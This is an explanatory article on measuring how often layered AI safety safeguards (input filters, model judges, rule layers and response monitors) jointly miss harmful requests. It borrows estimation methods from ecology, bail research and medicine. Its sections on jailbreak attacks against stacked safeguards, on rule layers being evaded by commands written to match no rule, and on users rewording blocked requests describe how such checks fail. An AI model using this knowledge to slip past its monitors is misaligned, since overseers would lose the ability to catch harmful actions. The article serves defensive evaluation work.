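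One of the four judges deferred to a person more often than the others. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions when referrals counted as catches, by far the lowest rate of the four, but an unexceptional 9.8% when they counted as misses. Of the 21 actions that only this judge caught, eight were referrals. Its misses were also less correlated with those of the other judges when referrals counted as catches, but most of that advantage disappeared when they counted as misses.

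Yang's evidence for the split between rules and judges is fairly strong on the pooled data, and the split reappeared when Yang collected the judges' verdicts again. However, Yang's tests could not establish that rules and judges fail independently in any of the four pairs, because the pairs shared too few misses to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

It is unclear how well the result generalizes. All three sets of actions came from the project that built the rule layer, and the project had patched its rules in response to one of them. On 558 risky shell scripts from another team, every layer missed more than half. The rule-and-judge pairs were a little under halfway from the floor to full independence on those scripts, compared with at least 86% of the way on Yang's pooled data.

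A layer that misses many dangerous actions is also not much use, even if its misses are independent of the other layers' misses. On the set covering cloud services and similar systems, the rule layer missed 53% of the dangerous actions, so even with independent misses it would let through about half of what a judge missed. Finally, nobody in the study was trying to get past the layers, and an attacker who can read the rules can write a command that matches none of them.

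### Hard cases or shared weaknesses?

Two layers can miss the same cases without sharing a flaw, because both will do worse on harmful cases that are harder to recognise.

The running example could arise this way. Suppose 640 of the 1,000 harmful requests are so blatant that both layers always catch them, and the other 360 are hard. The filter misses 200 of the hard ones. The monitor misses half of the hard ones, regardless of whether the filter blocked them. It therefore misses 100 of the 200 that the filter passed and 80 of the 160 that the filter blocked, as in the example. The two layers' misses are independent among the hard requests, so the correlation of 0.42 across all 1,000 comes entirely from including the blatant ones.

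The cause of the correlation matters for choosing a remedy, though it doesn't change how many harmful requests get through today. If two judges miss the same cases because they had similar training, a different kind of layer might catch them. But it may do no better if those cases are hard for anything that reads them.

The share of the correlation that comes from difficulty depends heavily on how difficulty is measured. Yang scored each action by how many of the layers outside the pair got it wrong. Difficulty then accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on whether the scoring included the rule layer and how it counted "review". Kohli instead used disagreement among 100 human annotators, which on the main data set explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. This may be because the models share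 weaknesses that people don't have, or because human disagreement is a poor guide to what models find hard.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied shared failures under deliberate attack. They argue that researchers have confused three quantities:

- Whether an attacker can achieve the same harmful goals against each safeguard, when the attacker is free to tailor a separate prompt to each one.
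- Whether two safeguards let through the same prompt.
- How often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack.

The identity for φ applies to the second quantity. The first can be high while the second is low, since an attacker might beat each of two safeguards with prompts that the other would have caught. Neither determines the third, because a layer that alters the prompt or the model's instructions changes the input to later layers.

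One study tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on 100 harmful requests. It recorded which requests an automated attack got the model to answer under each safeguard, then correlated these records for each pair of safeguards. The correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs with one unusually strong safeguard. This looks like solid evidence that the safeguards share a weakness.

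But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack several times against the model with no safeguards. The records of two of these runs correlated at 0.620 on average. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, and the baseline varied by 0.094 between runs. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond the attack's tendency to succeed on the same requests. When the researchers adjusted for how readily the undefended model answered each request, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On a second, more cautious model, the same adjustment reduced the correlation by only 34%, so neither percentage can be assumed to hold for another system.

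A low raw φ can also mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of how similar two layers are. The strong safeguard, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, let only 3% of the attacks succeed, and its correlations with the others were all between 0.01 and 0.11. Because it had so few failures to compare, those correlations are very weak evidence about whether its weaknesses are different. (A second type of attack succeeded against it 19% of the time, so its strength also depended on the attacker.) When Alotaibi and Ahmed scored the safeguards on the same 800 prompts, two of them had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything.

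Their measurements of the third quantity are the most worrying for a developer who tests layers one at a time. Without the strong classifier, 47% of the requests got past all six remaining safeguards when each was attacked separately, but 57% got through when the six were attacked together. The full stack of seven also refused more harmless prompts. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one caused a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Both target models are small and old by current standards, and the study covered only single-turn attacks, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to a modern system. Their cause probably does, because layers that change a prompt or a response will affect later layers in any stack.

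### Why shared catches cannot count shared misses

An operator can't see the harmful cases that every layer misses, but might try to estimate their number from the cases that the layers catch. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If half are, the first catch probably took about half the fish in the lake.

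This method is called capture-recapture. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015), in *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, give the standard formula for it, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

N = n₁(m + n₂)/m.

Here N is the estimated total, n₁ is the number in the first catch, m is the number in both catches, and n₂ is the number in the second catch only.

In the running example, n₁ is 800, n₂ is 100, and m is 720 if the operator can rerun the monitor on the blocked requests. The formula gives 800 × 820/720, or about 911 harmful requests. The two layers caught 900, so the formula implies that about 11 got past both, but the true number is 100.

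A related method, the removal estimator, doesn't need the monitor's verdicts on blocked requests. Rodriguez de Rivera and McCrea (2021), in *Removal modelling in ecology*, trace it back more than 80 years. The ecologist keeps the animals from each catch instead of releasing them, and assumes that every round of equal effort takes the same share of the animals that are left. The faster the catches shrink, the fewer animals must remain. This looks like a natural fit for a blocking system, where the filter removes its catches before the monitor starts. For two rounds the formula is

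N = n₁²/(n₁ − n₂).

With 800 requests blocked by the filter and 100 flagged by the monitor, the estimated total is 640,000/700, or about 914. Subtracting the 900 requests caught leaves about 14 missed by both layers, which is hardly better than 11.

Each estimate fails because the example breaks an assumption behind it. Capture-recapture assumes that the layers catch requests independently. The removal estimator assumes that the filter and the monitor catch the same share of the requests that reach them, but the filter catches 80% and the monitor 50%. This assumption is often wrong even in ecology, because the animals that are easiest to catch are caught first. Rodriguez de Rivera and McCrea note that ignoring such differences leads to underestimates. A filter and a monitor are also different instruments, so there is little reason to expect them to catch equal shares.

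Böhning and van der Heijden simulated a population of 1,000 in which each of two rounds of registration recorded half the people, mostly the same ones. Together, the two rounds missed 400 people, but both estimators put the total population at about 625, which implies that only 25 were missed. The rough agreement between the two methods in the running example is therefore not reassuring.

Epidemiologists run into this often. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews studies that combined hospital records with other registers. It notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting the case to the other register. A patient missing from one source is then more likely to be missing from the other, so the estimated total is too low.

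With only two layers, the operator can't measure the dependence between them and correct for it. Among the requests the filter missed, the monitor missed 100 and caught 100, so the odds of a miss are 1 to 1. Among those the filter caught, the monitor missed 80 and caught 720, so the odds are 1 to 9. The ratio of these odds is 9, and multiplying the estimate of about 11 by 9 gives the correct answer of 100. But calculating that ratio requires the number of requests that both layers missed, which is what the operator is trying to estimate.

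The estimate of missed requests depends heavily on how many of the caught requests the operator assumes were too blatant to miss. Suppose again that 640 of the 720 requests caught by both layers were that blatant. If the operator sets those aside and applies capture-recapture to the rest, the estimate is 80 × 100/80, or 100 missed requests, which is correct. If the operator instead assumes that 680 were that blatant, the estimate is 200, and with 712 it is 1,000. All of these assumptions fit the observed counts of 720, 80 and 100 exactly, so the operator cannot use those counts to tell which is right.

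Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) make the general point in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that two models can fit the observed data equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals, because they differ only in what they assume about the unobserved cases. They recommend producing no estimate if the analyst can't justify such an assumption from knowledge of the setting. This seems right for safety layers, where there are good reasons to reject the usual assumption of independence.

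A third layer helps somewhat, because the operator can then see how the first two are related among the requests that the third one catches. To extend this to the requests the third one misses, analysts usually assume that the odds ratio between the first two is the same there. Write n₁₁₀ for the number of requests that the first two layers catch and the third misses, and so on for the other combinations. The estimated number that all three miss is then

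n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁)/(n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁).

Suppose the third layer catches none of the 100 requests that got past the other two. Then n₀₀₁, the number that only the third layer catches, is zero. If the counts in the denominator are not zero, the formula's estimate of the number of requests missed by all three layers is also zero.

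## What can recorded data and differences in strictness recover?

Courts and hospitals have dealt for decades with outcomes that their own decisions hide. Researchers who study them fill the gap in two main ways. Some search the records for observed cases that resemble the unobserved ones. Others use disagreement between decision-makers, because a lenient judge may release the kind of defendant whom a strict judge jails.

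An operator needs these methods mainly for monitors that read responses or actions, because it cannot rerun those on blocked requests.

### The most lenient judge

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and described it using bail decisions. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that predicts which defendants will fail to return to court would make better release decisions than judges do. The model will recommend releasing some people whom judges jailed, and nobody knows whether those people would have returned to court if released.

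One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record. This can make the model look safer than it is, because judges also act on things that no database holds, perhaps a defendant's manner or a remark by a lawyer. If judges read these signs well, the jailed defendants are riskier than released defendants with identical records.

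Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid guessing about the jailed defendants with a method they call contraction. It needs a court where judges receive comparable cases and differ in how many people they release. The steps are:

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate and take that judge's entire caseload.
2. Rank the defendants this judge released by the model's risk score.
3. Strike out the riskiest until the share of the caseload still on release falls to the target rate.
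4. Count the failures among those who remain, and divide by the size of the whole caseload.

Suppose the most lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants. To compare the model with stricter judges who release 70%, the researcher removes the 200 defendants the model rates riskiest from the 900. The remaining 700 were all actually released, so their outcomes are known. If 60 of them failed to return, the model's failure rate is 60/1,000, or 6%. A stricter judge who released 700 defendants in a comparable 1,000 cases and saw 90 failures did worse at the same release rate, with a failure rate of 9%.

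The caseloads must be comparable. If the lenient judge hears mostly shoplifting cases, we learn little about the model from the 6%. The judge must also be lenient enough, because we can't use a caseload with a 90% release rate to find out what would happen at 95%. Contraction can therefore evaluate policies stricter than the most lenient one in the data, but not looser ones.

The lenient judge jailed 100 people, and contraction keeps them in jail even if the model would have released some of them. The 6% is therefore the failure rate of the judge and the model working in sequence, with the judge jailing 100 people and the model another 200. It is close to the model's own failure rate only if the model would have jailed most of the same 100. The estimate is also noisier if the lenient judge heard few cases.

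Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on real data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. They found it useful for comparing human decisions with a model's predictions, even where unrecorded factors influenced both the decisions and the outcomes.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Estimating outcomes at release rates above the most lenient judge's requires extrapolation. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) extrapolated in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, using records of 1,458,056 New York City arraignments between 2008 and 2013. They wanted to know whether judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again. This required estimating the share of each group that would commit such misconduct if judges released everyone.

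They begin with an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly all defendants. If her cases are a random draw, the misconduct rate among those she releases is close to the rate for all defendants. New York had no such judge, so they extended the trend among real judges with high release rates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct from 24%, 26% and 28% of those they release. A straight line through these points reaches 30% at full release.

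By the most conservative estimate, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, and 4.2 points of this gap (62%) remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The main finding held under different extrapolation methods. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) used the same differences in strictness between judges to correct algorithms that had learned only from released defendants, which made their predictions more accurate.

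An advantage of this approach is that it needs no theory of how judges decide. It works even if a strict judge sometimes releases someone whom a lenient judge would have jailed. But it does need the right curve, and there are no data at the far end to check it. This is a minor problem when the most lenient judges release nearly everyone, but a serious one when the most lenient decision-maker in the data still stops most of the cases that matter.

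### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate a quick test for a disease. To check its results, they need a definitive test, which doctors order only for some patients because it may be invasive or expensive. The resulting error is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes as an early discussion of it.

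The correction that bears Begg and Greenes's names takes the disease rate among verified patients with a given quick-test result and applies it to everyone with that result. Let T = 1 if the quick test is positive, D = 1 if the patient has the disease, and V = 1 if the doctor ordered the definitive test. Then

P(T = 1 | D = 1) = P(T = 1) P(D = 1 | T = 1, V = 1) / Σₜ P(T = t) P(D = 1 | T = t, V = 1),

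where the sum runs over t = 0 and t = 1. The left side is the share of diseased patients that the quick test catches, and one minus it is the miss rate.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients:

| Quick test | Patients | Verified | Diseased among verified | Estimated diseased among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 200 | 160 | 80 | 100 |
| Negative | 800 | 80 | 8 | 80 |

Among verified patients, the quick test missed 8 of 88 cases of disease, or 9%. But doctors verified most of the positives and only a tenth of the negatives, and all the missed cases are among the negatives. The correction estimates 80 misses among 180 cases, or 44%. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer. It counts each verified negative as ten patients because a negative had a one-in-ten chance of being verified.

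The formula assumes that, among patients with the same quick-test result, a doctor's decision to verify did not depend on whether the patient was ill. If doctors also considered age or symptoms, and the records contain them, the analyst can apply the formula separately to each group of similar patients. If doctors relied on something the records lack, the correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose they verified the 80 negatives because those patients looked unwell, and only 1% of the other 720 had the disease. The quick test would then have missed about 15 of 115 cases, or 13%, which is much closer to the uncorrected estimate of 9% than to the corrected 44%.

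### When doctors know more than the record

Schubert and colleagues studied models for detecting heart attacks and related conditions from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The definitive test is catheterization, in which doctors examine the heart's arteries from the inside. To predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days, the team fine-tuned three models on emergency patients who had undergone catheterization. The models' AUCs among catheterized patients ranged from 0.740 to 0.770.

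They then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient received neither catheterization nor a stress test. Nobody knew which of these patients had blocked arteries, so the researchers checked the scores against deaths and other serious cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUC fell to between 0.381 and 0.478. Part of the drop may come from measuring a different outcome, but an AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and means that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer serious events.

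The proposed explanation is that some heart disease barely shows on an ECG. Doctors catheterize a patient with a reassuring ECG only if something else alarms them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among catheterized patients, a reassuring ECG therefore tends to accompany hidden disease, and a model trained on these patients can learn to treat it as a warning sign.

This effect can be strong in their simulation, where hidden disease is unrelated to the ECG in the population as a whole. When testing is fully targeted at patients who show other signs of disease, their settings imply that tested patients with the most reassuring ECGs have about six times the population's odds of hidden disease, while those with the most worrying ECGs have the same odds as the population. The model's AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38.

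Weighting the simulated patients by their chance of being tested, given only the ECG, did not prevent the reversal. Weighting by the true chance, which also depended on signs the model was not given, restored a useful ranking. The weighting method was sound, but the ECG alone did not contain enough information about why doctors had ordered the test.

Weighting can also leave a model's predictions almost unchanged. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five ways of handling missing bail outcomes. Training on released defendants gave much the same predictions with inverse-probability weights as without them, although the choice among the five methods did affect the model's behaviour. Since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, the similarity doesn't show that either set of predictions was right.

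Doctors may withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, and once the patient dies, no one can check whether they were right. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, argue that corrections based on recorded features are hard to justify here, because the decision may also depend on bedside impressions that nobody wrote down. In their data, 1,429 of 2,497 patients had no usable outcome, because of such a decision or because another fatal condition intervened.

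Three to five experts per patient estimated the chance of recovery under continued treatment. Models with similar AUCs on patients with known outcomes gave substantially different probabilities for patients whose outcomes were unknown. The experts' estimates cannot establish which model is right, but they reveal a disagreement that the usual performance figures don't show.

### Cases that nobody ever observes

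Even with a complete record of the decision-maker's reasons, the correction needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Formally, P(V = 1 | X = x) must be greater than 0 for every combination x of recorded features. If doctors in the example had verified none of the 800 negatives, there would be no data to estimate the disease rate in that group, and reweighting the verified patients would not help.

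De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that overlap rarely holds when people's predictions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Everyone decides the easiest cases the same way. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants can give such a person a risk score only by extrapolating from people accused of other crimes.

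Their remedy is to trust the experts in cases where the experts almost always agree. They first model the human decision, which the records show for every case. Where the estimated chance of observing an outcome is below a small number ε, they fill in the outcome that the experts' decision implies. Standard weighting can then handle the remaining cases.

They tested this on records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Data on whether a child was later placed outside the home exist only for referrals that call workers sent for investigation. With ε at 0.05, the remedy made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because call workers screened out few referrals with high confidence. In a partly artificial version with many easy cases, a model trained only on investigated referrals did poorly on those that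 workers had confidently screened out, and evaluating it on investigated referrals alone did not reveal the problem. The remedy depends on the experts being right whenever they agree, which the researchers acknowledge may fail if experts share a misconception.

### A filter's reasons are on record

A judge's reasons are partly hidden, but judges differ, so similar defendants get different decisions. An AI filter, by contrast, blocks requests based on a score that the developer can store. But a filter with a fixed threshold blocks every request that scores above it, so the monitor receives none of those requests and overlap fails completely in that range.

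*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) illustrates how much a live log might lack. The study used Jev, a monitoring system, to score prompts for harm from 0 to 1. In one arrangement, Jev blocks prompts that score 0.90 or more, lets those below 0.30 through without review, and checks the model's response to those in between. To test different thresholds offline, the researchers generated a response to each of the 970 prompts in advance. The model answered 774 of them, and Jev scored every answer. In live use, Jev would have scored only the 79 answers whose prompts fell in the middle range. Another 481 answers would not have existed, because Jev would have blocked their prompts.

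The remedy of De-Arteaga and colleagues does not fill this gap, because it supplies labels but not the monitor's verdicts. A developer might reasonably assume that nearly every prompt with an extreme filter score is harmful, and label those prompts accordingly. But assuming that the monitor would have agreed with the filter presupposes what the evaluation is meant to measure.

The closest published work is on payment fraud. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) describes systems at Meta that block a transaction when recorded risk signals meet a fixed rule. Once a transaction is blocked, nobody can be certain whether it was fraudulent. Allowing a control group of such transactions would show this, but Tocker notes that it lets bad activity through and that product or regulatory constraints often rule it out.

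Tocker's alternative is to fit a model that predicts fraud from the risk signals, using the transactions that went through, and then apply it to those the threshold blocked. One version averages the model's predictions for the blocked transactions. Another matches each blocked transaction with the ten unblocked ones closest in predicted risk and uses their actual outcomes.

In simulations where the model had the right form, averaging the predictions missed the true fraud rate by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 10.7 for inverse-probability weighting. Weighting is expected to do poorly here because a fixed rule gives a blocked transaction no chance of being observed, so there is no valid weight to estimate. On a public set of card payments, where Tocker imposed mock blocking rules and could check the answers, matching was off by 3.3 points on average and weighting by 8.8.

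These results are respectable, but they depend on the pattern below the threshold continuing above it. When Tocker simulated fraud that depended on one signal in a way the model did not allow for, the average errors of the better methods grew to about 4 points. Confidence intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only about three quarters of the time, so an operator with a wrong model would also be too confident in it.

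For a safety monitor, the equivalent would be to model how the monitor's miss rate changes with the filter's score among harmful requests that got through, and extrapolate that relationship to the blocked ones. In the running example, the model would have to predict a 10% miss rate on blocked requests from data on passed requests, where the rate is 50%. It might succeed if misses become steadily rarer as the score rises. But if the filter blocks every prompt in some unusual encoding, and the monitor can't read responses in that encoding, the miss rate would jump for scores above the blocking threshold, and the log would contain no sign of it.

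An operator can use the log to make a reasonable forecast for a slightly looser filter, because a request just above the threshold probably resembles one just below it. Forecasting what would happen with no filter at all is much harder.

### Lenient filters in place of lenient judges

An operator may have something like a lenient judge without planning it. Developers change thresholds, filters break down, new versions reach some users before others, and a company's products may use different filters. In each case, the monitor receives requests that a stricter filter would have blocked. The bail studies tested the court methods only on people's decisions, so applying them to these differences relies on analogy.

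Suppose the operator in the running example has a period with a looser threshold on the same filter, and the traffic is otherwise the same. The looser filter blocks only 500 of the 1,000 harmful requests:

| Filter | Harmful requests passed | Missed by the monitor | After-filter miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10% |
| Looser | 500 | 140 | 28% | 14% |
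| None (never observed) | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 18% |

The operator can learn the first two rows by labelling the blocked prompts and auditing the unflagged traffic. The third has to be extrapolated, and the result depends heavily on which rate the operator uses. A straight line through the two joint miss rates gives 20.7% with no filter, fairly close to the true 18%. A straight line through the two after-filter miss rates gives minus 9%, which is impossible. The two rates are the same quantity when there is no filter, so the estimates should agree, yet both lines fit the observed points perfectly. The high release rates among New York's judges made this kind of ambiguity less serious than it is with a filter that still blocks half of the harmful requests.

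Contraction requires less and works well with filters. If two thresholds apply to the same score, the stricter one blocks everything the looser one blocks and more, so the condition about the lenient judge's own jailings holds automatically. The operator can use the looser filter's log to work out how the monitor would perform behind any stricter threshold, as long as a block would not change what users ask next.

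This also lets the operator check whether the two sets of traffic are comparable, by removing every request that scored above the current threshold from the looser filter's log. The remaining requests should look like the current filter's log, with 200 harmful requests for every 1,000 received and 100 of them missed by the monitor. If they don't, something besides the threshold has changed. Passing the check is encouraging but not conclusive, because it doesn't cover the requests above the current threshold, which are the ones the operator hoped to learn about.

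One likely reason for failing the check, with no close parallel in bail, is that blocked users can often try again with different wording. A strict filter may therefore lead users to write some of the subtle harmful requests that later get past it, while a looser filter would have let their blunt first attempts through. The court methods assume that the choice of judge affects the record only through who gets released, and retries violate the equivalent assumption for filters.

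Comparing traffic before and after a threshold change can also mislead, because whatever prompted the change may have altered the traffic too. For example, a developer might tighten a filter because a new attack is spreading. Operators who use another company's filter may not know when its strictness changed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, an auditing system built to track moderation by language models over time, including unannounced changes. An operator could check for such changes by regularly running a fixed set of prompts through the filter and recording the scores.

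An outage comes closest to the supremely lenient judge if the system lets requests through when the filter fails. Many systems would reasonably stop all requests instead, leaving the monitor with nothing to check. Outages are also short. If 5,000 requests arrived during one, the rates in the running example imply that about 50 would be harmful, of which the filter would normally have blocked 40. The monitor would miss about four of those 40. The fault that caused the outage might also affect the monitor, and attackers who noticed the outage might send far more harmful requests than usual.

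Products can differ greatly in how much their filters block. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, made 600 attempts with each of several models. Content filters blocked 585 attempts for Claude Fable 5.1, 206 for Claude Fable 5 and none for GPT-6 Astra. But products also differ in their users and in the model behind each filter. A monitor that reads responses might catch more behind one filter only because that product's model writes more openly harmful answers.

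A staged rollout is the most promising of these sources, because the old and new filters run at the same time on similar traffic. The comparison becomes unreliable if the new version goes first to employees or trusted customers, or if users can switch versions after a block. An operator can prevent most of these problems by assigning accounts to versions at random and keeping each account on the same version. Even then, the operator cannot learn how the monitor would handle requests that both versions block, which may include the most dangerous ones.

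## How narrowly can the unknown miss rate be bounded?

Extrapolation gives a single estimate of the miss rate for requests that no filter passed, but operators can't confirm it from the log. A more cautious approach is to calculate a range by assuming the best about every unseen case, then the worst. The true rate must lie between the two results.

### The best case and the worst case

In the running example, the monitor's full-traffic miss rate is 10% if it would have caught all 800 blocked requests and 90% if it would have missed them all.

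Let b be the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, m the monitor's after-filter miss rate, and u its unknown miss rate on the blocked requests. Then

full-traffic miss rate = (1 − b)m + bu.

Since u must lie between 0 and 1, the lower limit is (1 − b)m, which is the joint miss rate, and the upper limit is (1 − b)m + b. The width of the range therefore equals the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, here 80 percentage points, and the range widens if the filter blocks a larger share. More traffic gives the operator a more precise estimate of each limit but doesn't narrow the range.

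Even a range this wide is enough for some decisions. An operator who would remove the filter only if the monitor alone missed less than 5% of harmful requests can already decide to keep the filter, because the monitor's miss rate is at least 10%.

### Assuming that blocked requests are no harder

If we assume the blocked requests are no harder for the monitor than the ones that got through, u is at most m, which is 50%, and the upper limit falls from 90% to 50%. This assumption seems reasonable when the filter mostly stops blatant requests.

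This is the same as assuming that φ, the correlation between the two layers' misses, is not negative. The assumption looks fairly safe for two model judges like Yang's, whose misses were clearly correlated, but less so for a judge paired with a list of text patterns, where the correlation was close to zero. Developers who chose layers with different strengths have the least reason to rely on it. For example, a filter trained on chemistry might block requests full of technical terms that a general-purpose monitor wouldn't recognise as dangerous.

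The assumption that blocked requests are no harder than passed ones can also hold within every topic and still fail overall. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 harmful requests concern chemistry. The filter blocks 700 of them and passes 50, of which the monitor misses 40, or 80%. Of the other 250, the filter blocks 100 and passes 150, of which the monitor misses 60, or 40%. If the assumption holds within each topic, the monitor could miss up to 80% of the 750 and 40% of the 250, for a total of 700 misses. The upper limit is therefore 70%, not the 50% calculated from all the passed requests together. An operator who knows the topics should calculate the maximum number of misses for each one and add them up.

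A period with a looser filter also narrows the bounds. The looser filter described earlier passed 500 harmful requests, of which the monitor missed 140. The lower limit rises to 14%, and the upper limit falls to 64% because only 500 requests remain unseen. Of the 300 requests that only the stricter filter blocks, the monitor missed 40, or 13.3%. If the 500 requests that both filters block are no harder for the monitor to catch than those 300, it would miss at most 67 of them, and the upper limit falls to 20.7%. A straight line through the two joint miss rates gave the same figure as a forecast, but using it only as an upper limit requires a weaker assumption.

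| Data and assumption | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Current filter, no assumption | 10% | 90% |
| Current filter, blocked requests no harder than passed ones | 10% | 50% |
| Looser filter, no assumption | 14% | 64% |
| Looser filter, still-blocked requests no harder than the 300 newly passed | 14% | 20.7% |

The true rate of 18% lies inside all four ranges. It would fall outside the last range if the looser filter still blocked a group of requests that the monitor handled badly.

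### Live and offline systems

An operator choosing between two systems may need to know only how much their performance differs. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a randomized trial can sometimes measure this difference even when it can't measure either system's performance on its own. They compare judges who see an algorithm's advice with judges who don't. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains their results by distinguishing live systems from offline ones.

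A live system's decisions take effect, so they produce outcomes. When a loan officer approves an applicant, the lender eventually finds out whether the applicant repays, but nobody can see what the officer would have decided about the same applicant with different advice. An offline system's decisions have no effect, but anyone can run it on past cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A judge makes a miss by releasing someone who goes on to commit a new crime, and raises a false alarm by demanding cash bail from someone who would have committed none. A miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs ℓ01, so ℓ01 = 0.1 means that one miss is as bad as ten false alarms. A system's average error cost is

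R = p10 + ℓ01 × p01,

where p10 is the share of all cases that are misses and p01 the share that are false alarms. In each subscript, the first digit is the outcome if the judge releases the person (1 for a new crime) and the second is the decision (1 for cash bail).

A court can't observe p01, because it never learns how the people it held would have behaved if released. It can, however, measure how p01 differs between two randomly chosen groups of cases. Apart from chance, the two groups contain the same share of people who would commit no crime, and the judge either releases each of them or demands bail. If the judge releases ten more of these people per 1,000 cases in one group, the judge must be demanding bail from ten fewer. Writing R₁ for the judge's error cost with advice and R₀ for the cost without it,

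R₁ − R₀ = [p10 with advice − p10 without] − ℓ01 × [p00 with advice − p00 without],

where p00 is the share of cases in which the judge releases someone who commits no crime. The court observes all four shares, so the only uncertainty in the difference comes from sampling. (One line of the published article has the sign of the last bracket reversed, but the theorem that follows it is correct.)

### Why an offline system can only be bounded

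Suppose the court wants to know how the algorithm would do by itself. Let D be the judge's decision and A the algorithm's, each equal to 1 for cash bail and 0 for release. When they agree, they do equally well. When the judge released someone the algorithm would have given cash bail, the court knows how that person behaved.

The difficulty is the people the judge held and the algorithm would have released, for whom D = 1 and A = 0. If such a person would have committed a crime, the algorithm makes a miss and the judge is right, which puts the algorithm 1 behind. If not, the judge has raised a false alarm and the algorithm is ℓ01 ahead. Each of these cases can therefore shift the comparison by 1 + ℓ01, and the range for the difference in error cost has width

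(1 + ℓ01) Pr(D = 1, A = 0),

where Pr(D = 1, A = 0) is their share of all cases.

A trial with two live systems can narrow the width left by one, as D'Amour illustrates with two groups of loan officers. In an invented example, the offline model would approve 600 of every 1,000 applicants. Strict officers approve 400 of those 600, of whom 380 repay and 20 default. Permissive officers, working on a comparable 1,000 applicants, approve 450 of the model's 600, of whom 350 repay and 100 default.

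The strict group alone leaves 200 of the model's approvals unknown, and the permissive group alone leaves 150. Combining them leaves only 120 unknown, because the strict group shows that at least 380 of the 600 would repay, the permissive group shows that at least 100 would default, and nobody can do both. If the two errors have equal costs, the width falls to 24 percentage points, from 40 with the strict group alone or 30 with the permissive group alone.

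The bound can't be tightened further without more assumptions, because nobody knows which applicants both groups of officers would have approved. Adding the second group also doesn't tighten it if the permissive officers approve at least as many repayers and at least as many defaulters as the second group does.

### The bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge either demands cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula that scores people using their age and nine facts about their criminal history. The scores feed into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, chance determined whether the judge saw this recommendation. These were interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present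 the results as an illustration of the method.

The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation and in 24.5% when the judge had. Seeing it did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Imai (2025), one of the researchers, provides the counts needed to check this by hand in slides with the same title.

Without the PSA, the judge released someone who then committed a new crime in 211 of 943 cases. With it, this happened in 202 of 948 cases, so misses fell by 1.07 percentage points. Releases not followed by a new crime rose from 494 to 503, or by 0.67 points, so false alarms must have fallen by the same amount. Counting misses and false alarms equally, the total error rate fell by 1.74 points. But the 95% margin of error on this simple calculation is about plus or minus 7 points, so a difference this small could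 easily be due to chance.

The PSA never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only bound its performance. The judge required cash bail where the PSA would have accepted a signature bond in 9.4% of the cases decided without its recommendation and 7.4% of those decided with it. If both kinds of error count equally and all other recorded information is ignored, the range would be about 19 percentage points wide using only the first group and about 15 using only the second.

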